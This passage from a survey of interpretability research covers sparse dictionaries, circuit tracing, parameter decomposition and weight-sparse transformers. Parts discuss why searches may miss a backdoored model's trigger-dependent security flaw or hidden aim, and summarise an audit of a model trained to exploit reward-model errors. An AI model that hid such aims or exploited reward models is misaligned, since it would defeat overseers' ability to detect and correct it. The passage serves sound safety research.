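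They also found that a score can be too high. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, so a dictionary can predict their positions without information about the current board. At the network's first layer, where probes find little information about the current board, the board reconstruction score was 0.52 with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

Sometimes a dictionary lacks a latent for a concept because the network itself does not represent the concept well. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts, even the probes had an F1 score below 0.95, and the dictionaries did worst on these same concepts. A missing latent is therefore better evidence of a fault in the dictionary when a probe can detect the concept.

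Dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes did about equally well on standard scores such as loss recovered. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on these games. Results for language models could well be worse, because language has far more properties than a chessboard, and many of them are much rarer.

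### Tracing the computation on one prompt

Circuit tracing is meant to explain how a model arrives at its output on a particular prompt. Shi and colleagues describe a version, published by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, that replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in the transcoder takes its input from the activation at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

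Separate dictionaries for each layer learn the same feature repeatedly, because a transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total, where a direction that one layer writes remains until a later layer cancels it. The cross-layer transcoder addresses this problem. On a prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at the first layer. But in the per-layer version, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, and if the model does this too, the shorter explanation leaves out part of its computation.

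A feature could also be spread across layers in a stronger sense, with each layer holding only part of it. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues found crosscoder latents with sizeable directions in most layers, and these directions sometimes drift from one layer to the next. Such a latent could reflect a feature that several layers store jointly, or one that forms early and that later layers amplify. If layers store features jointly, a dictionary for one layer could miss them or find only fragments of them.

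Dictionaries for nearby parts of the model don't capture most of what one dictionary misses. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of each component that feeds into that layer. No component's reconstruction predicted more than about 10% of the error.

Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's mistakes by adding an error node at every token and layer, which supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the latents cover the computation. Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of the prompts.

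The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels through latents without passing through any error node. The 10-million-latent transcoder scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through at least one error node. Per-layer transcoders of the same total size scored 0.37.

Much of that gain seems to come from shorter paths. A related measure, the completeness score, measures how much of each node's input comes from latents, and it was nearly the same for the two designs, at 0.80 and 0.78. But paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the others. If each step independently avoids errors with probability 0.80 or 0.78, whole paths avoid them about 60% or 40% of the time (0.80^2.3 and 0.78^3.7), which is close to the scores measured for whole paths.

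How much the transcoder misses depends on the measure. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but it missed about 20% of the direct input to important nodes and about 39% of the influence on the output, and it failed to match the model's top prediction on 50% of prompts.

The part of the explanation that runs through latents can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

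The replacement also copies the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from earlier tokens. So it can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token that information came from. In the line-breaking task, where heads attend depends on the character count, so an explanation with fixed patterns would omit the central step. Researchers have since begun to trace the signals that determine where heads attend.

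Lindsey and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, Lindsey's team judged that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey's team chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure is weak evidence of the success rate on prompts in general.

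Marks and colleagues had earlier tested what happens when the errors are removed. In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, but removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits they interpreted scored only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model's performance.

### From "not found" to "not there"

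Suppose researchers search a dictionary for latents related to a dangerous skill or a hidden aim and find none. They can conclude that the model lacks the skill or aim only if five premises hold:

1. **The text activated it.** A model could have learned to add a security flaw to code only when a certain company's name appears. If no text in the sample mentions the company in that setting, the activations contain no trace of the behaviour, and no dictionary can learn it. The weights still contain it.
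2. **The researchers looked in the right place.** The model might represent the aim at other layers, at other tokens, or in the choice of where its attention heads attend.
3. **It takes the form of a feature.** Smith's chess example showed that a system can have a reason for a move without storing the reason anywhere explicitly. An aim could similarly consist of many separate habits that lead to the same result.
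4. **The dictionary gave it a latent.** A rare feature may have no latent, and absorption can silence a latent exactly where it matters. Stitching has also shown that small dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain.
5. **The researchers would recognise the latent.** A latent with the label "deception" may respond to stories about deception, while the one involved in the model's own deception has a label that nobody thought to search for.

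A model can know about something even when a search of the dictionary finds no latent for it. Sonnet knew about all of the London boroughs, but a search of the largest dictionary found no latent for about 40% of them.

If a search for a particular aim in a model finds nothing, that is some evidence that the model doesn't have it. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the aim, and that the search would find it 60% of the time if it were there and never report it if it weren't. After the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If the search would find the aim 99% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the search finds aims that exist, and for hidden aims in language models that rate is unknown.

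### Bounding what is missing

Researchers could estimate how much of what a model has learned a search finds by testing the search on things they know the model has learned. These could be facts the model can state or aims the researchers trained into it. The known items have to resemble the unknown ones. If a search finds 95% of common facts and 40% of rare ones, researchers should use the 40% figure when they are looking for something rare. Aims trained in for the test may also be easier to find than ones that arose during ordinary training.

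The amount of text also limits how common an unseen feature can be. If a feature never activates in n independent samples, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Researchers often train an SAE on 500 million tokens. If we treat these as independent, a feature that never activates occurs less than once in about 170 million tokens, which still allows 6,000 occurrences in a trillion tokens of use. The bound applies only to text like the sample, so it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately writes an unusual prompt.

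Researchers can search the residual error for a specific piece of knowledge. For each London borough without a feature in the dictionary, they could train one probe on the reconstructions and another on the residual errors. If only the probe on the errors succeeds, the dictionary has lost information that the activation contained. They could then replace the activation with the reconstruction and ask the model to list the boroughs. If the model leaves some out, and adding the residual error back restores them, the residual error matters for that behaviour.

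Two search methods can also be used together to roughly estimate the total number of features, including those neither found. Suppose one method finds 60 features of some kind, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. If the methods miss features independently, the total is about 60 × 50/40, or 75. The two lists together contain 70, so only about 5 are missing. But the methods probably miss many of the same features, just as larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the true total is probably higher than 75.

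None of these bounds covers knowledge that nobody thinks to test and that no available text activates. Methods that divide up the model's weights have an advantage here, because the weights hold this knowledge whether or not any text activates it, and the components must add up to the weights. Researchers would still need inputs on which the model uses a component to find out what that component does.

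## Other units, and choosing units by purpose

Dictionaries learned from activations split features, hide them and vary between training runs. Better training may fix some of this, but activations may also be the wrong thing to divide. Some researchers now divide a network's weights instead, or train networks whose weights are simple enough to read. Others choose whichever units work best for the task, rather than trying to find the true ones.

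### Why activations might mislead

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that describe the activations well but that the network's own computations don't use. This is because activations have structure from the data as well as from the network's mechanisms.

For example, suppose activations fall into four tight clusters, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which correspond to novels, news, recipes and contracts. A dictionary that allows one active latent per input would learn four latents, each with a clear label. But if the next layer reads only the first entry, it treats novels and news alike, and recipes and contracts alike. The four latents would then describe the text correctly but misdescribe the computation, because they separate types of text that the next layer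 doesn't distinguish.

Heap and colleagues found easily labelled latents in untrained networks, which supports this argument because those networks had learned nothing. However, the argument applies mainly to layers studied in isolation. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, for instance, take later layers into account. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader pointed out that activations can show when a space divides into independent parts, such as colour and shape. The reply was that this doesn't show whether the model uses the division, but also that the post's case is "not a knockdown argument".

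This objection applies only partly to transcoders, because they approximate a computation. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder replaces part of the network with a wider layer, often with different nonlinear units. It can therefore produce similar outputs through computations that the original network couldn't perform.

### Dividing up the weights

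*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the reasoning for the alternative, parameter decomposition: if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network needs for any given input.

Many sets of components add up to the same weights. Suppose a layer copies its two-entry input unchanged, and every input lies along either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its weight matrix could be split into one component that copies the first entry and one that copies the second, or into two components that copy the parts of the input along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each input needs only one component from the first pair but both from the second, so the method favors the first pair.

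*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced an attribution-based version of parameter decomposition in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network again with only the most important components. Training pushes the output of this second run to match the original. It also pushes the components to sum to the original weights and to have low rank, meaning they read and write along few directions. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory.

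*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) followed in June with a cheaper version. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, trains a second network to predict which ones matter, and tests the predictions with random ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues built on it in April 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

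Each subcomponent reads the activation along v_c, by taking a dot product, and writes the result along u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Δ is the part of the weights that the subcomponents miss, and training keeps it small. The method then works as follows:

1. A second network takes the activations as input and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
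2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Δ always has an importance of 0.
3. The method runs the network with these altered weights and penalises changes in its predictions. It chooses some multipliers at random and others by searching for the most damaging ones.
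4. Two further penalties favour low importances and break up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.

The search for damaging multipliers makes it harder to split a mechanism into pieces that don't exist in the network. Suppose a layer copies a plane of activations unchanged, and its inputs are the seven days of the week, represented as points on a circle in that plane. A decomposition could have seven subcomponents, each copying only the part of the input along one day's direction. The subcomponent for the input's day would give the right output by itself. But if the other six stay on while Δ is off, the output is 3.5 times the correct length. The method requires the right output in both cases, so it penalises this decomposition heavily.

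Earlier versions of the method had recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They provided 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Training used about 10,000 of these, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. A language model rated the subcomponents' activating examples about as coherent as those of ordinary transcoder latents, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

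The subcomponents also divided the attention layers differently than heads do. One pair, acting across several heads, made the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended substantially to them. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have found only parts of this mechanism.

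The next table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are on. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on (without Δ) | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
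| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents, the model performs about as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training. That is a substantial loss, though Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly the whole model at once, while most studies of SAEs replace a single layer. The decomposition was also fragile. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because a search can exploit random interference that almost never affects the model, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

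### Whether weights have one correct decomposition

Parameter decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use after training was always between 6,500 and 7,000, by their count for this test. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

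They also checked whether units in a small decomposition had several counterparts in one eight times as large. In single-layer transcoders, 57% of latents did, compared with only 2.7% of subcomponents. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 and subcomponents from different runs are often less similar than that. Many probably had no counterpart at all.

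Agreement between training runs is poor. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's writing direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48. For reading directions it was 0.52, and before training both were about 0.13. Single-layer transcoders with their usual loss scored 0.81, but those trained on the model's output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition and think a network may have a space of equally good ones.

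Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, respond by using activations again. They pair each weight component with a latent from a dictionary trained at the same time, so that the component is on exactly when the latent is active. The components that are on must together reproduce the weight matrix's output. Cao and colleagues tested this on one matrix in each of three models. For the scores in the table, a language model had to pick out the example that did not belong to a component, and guessing would score 0.20.

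| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components paired with latents | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

These results suggest that VPD may not scale easily to larger models. But Cao and colleagues trained it on one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. Unlike VPD, Cao and colleagues' own method does not require that the components add up to the weights or that the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. They had found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, the components could inherit splitting and absorption from the dictionary they are paired with.

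Completeness is also a problem, even though a VPD decomposition accounts for all of the weights in the matrices it covers. If none of the text used to train the decomposition triggers a behaviour, such as the hidden security flaw in the earlier example, removing the weights behind it would not change the model's predictions on that text. Training therefore does not favour grouping those weights into a component of their own, and researchers could have every component and still not recognise the behaviour.

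### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers could also train a network to be easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models about one in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

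To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These parts had about one sixteenth as many connections as the parts found in ordinary dense models that predict text equally well.

The circuit for closing a string needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

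A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. The model decides whether it is inside a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had designed the task to test.

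Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose to explain circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

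Evidence that the findings transfer to ordinary models is mixed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many nonzero weights individually in sparse models but not in dense ones.

Gao and colleagues also propose explaining an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. They call their results preliminary. The part of each bridge that maps dense activations to sparse ones works like an SAE encoder, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so even a very accurate translation wouldn't show that the dense model computes its answers the same way the sparse one does.

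### Judging units by their use

Many tasks don't require the network's true units. For example, a company that wants to detect harmful requests needs a detector that works, which it can test. On this view, a unit is good if it serves its purpose better than the alternatives. The finding that SAE latents are not canonical then doesn't rule out using them, but they have to outperform simpler methods.

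*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models toward 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
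| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.894 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary, and it still beat the latents. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, beat both by a wide margin.

The latents performed poorly partly because the researchers chose them by their labels, which describe the texts that activate a latent rather than its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that few latents both capture a pattern in the input and have a clear effect on the output. Leaving out latents with little effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three. The same improvement would raise the score of 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, which is above the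 score for difference in means but far below that for prompting.

Results for detection were similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including under conditions where a good dictionary might help, such as few examples or incorrect labels. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the best available result.

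Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after a similar test. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request not in the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which favours choosing problems where progress can be measured and trying simple methods first.

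These are fair tests of whether SAEs are the best tool for acting on a known concept, but they are weaker evidence about whether latents match features. An ordinary probe can combine every direction that helps, so it could beat even a perfectly identified feature. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of the six levels of claim.

### Finding what nobody has named

Probes and differences in means need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend sparse autoencoders for finding concepts that no one has specified. For example, a researcher might have thousands of headlines and want to know what makes people click on them. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary offers thousands of candidate properties, and the researcher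 can test the most promising ones on new headlines.

Latents can serve this purpose even if the model doesn't use them. Structure that comes from the data is a problem when explaining a network, but here it is what the researcher wants to find. Even a split latent can be useful if it suggests a hypothesis that holds up on new data.

Discovery can also help audit a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

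Three teams found the objective, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth team failed, but it had no access to the model's weights or training data. The audit is therefore good evidence that SAEs can provide useful leads, but not that they were necessary. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the supposed errors. A model that acquired an objective without such documents could be much harder to audit.

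### What the purpose-based view gives up

When researchers choose a unit for one task, they have evidence only about that task. If a probe detects 99% of known harmful requests, its developers have good reason to use it on similar requests. They learn little about whether it will detect new kinds of harmful requests, and nothing about what else the model represents. They can test the probe again whenever conditions change, but only on dangers they have thought of.

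The true units would matter most to someone who wants to show that something is absent, for example by checking every feature on a list. That plan relies on something like the strong feature hypothesis, and success on particular tasks cannot substitute for that hypothesis. True units should also help researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, because the network would reuse the same components across inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a separate component for each input could reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly on the training text but reveal nothing about new text.

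True units might also matter for editing models. Bushnaq and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a manual edit, in which they changed what one subcomponent writes so that their model would finish emoticons with the letter "o". They chose this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents. The manual edit disturbed predictions across ordinary text less than fine-tuning on 10 examples did, but more than fine-tuning on 947 examples, so knowing the unit was no longer an advantage once there was enough data.
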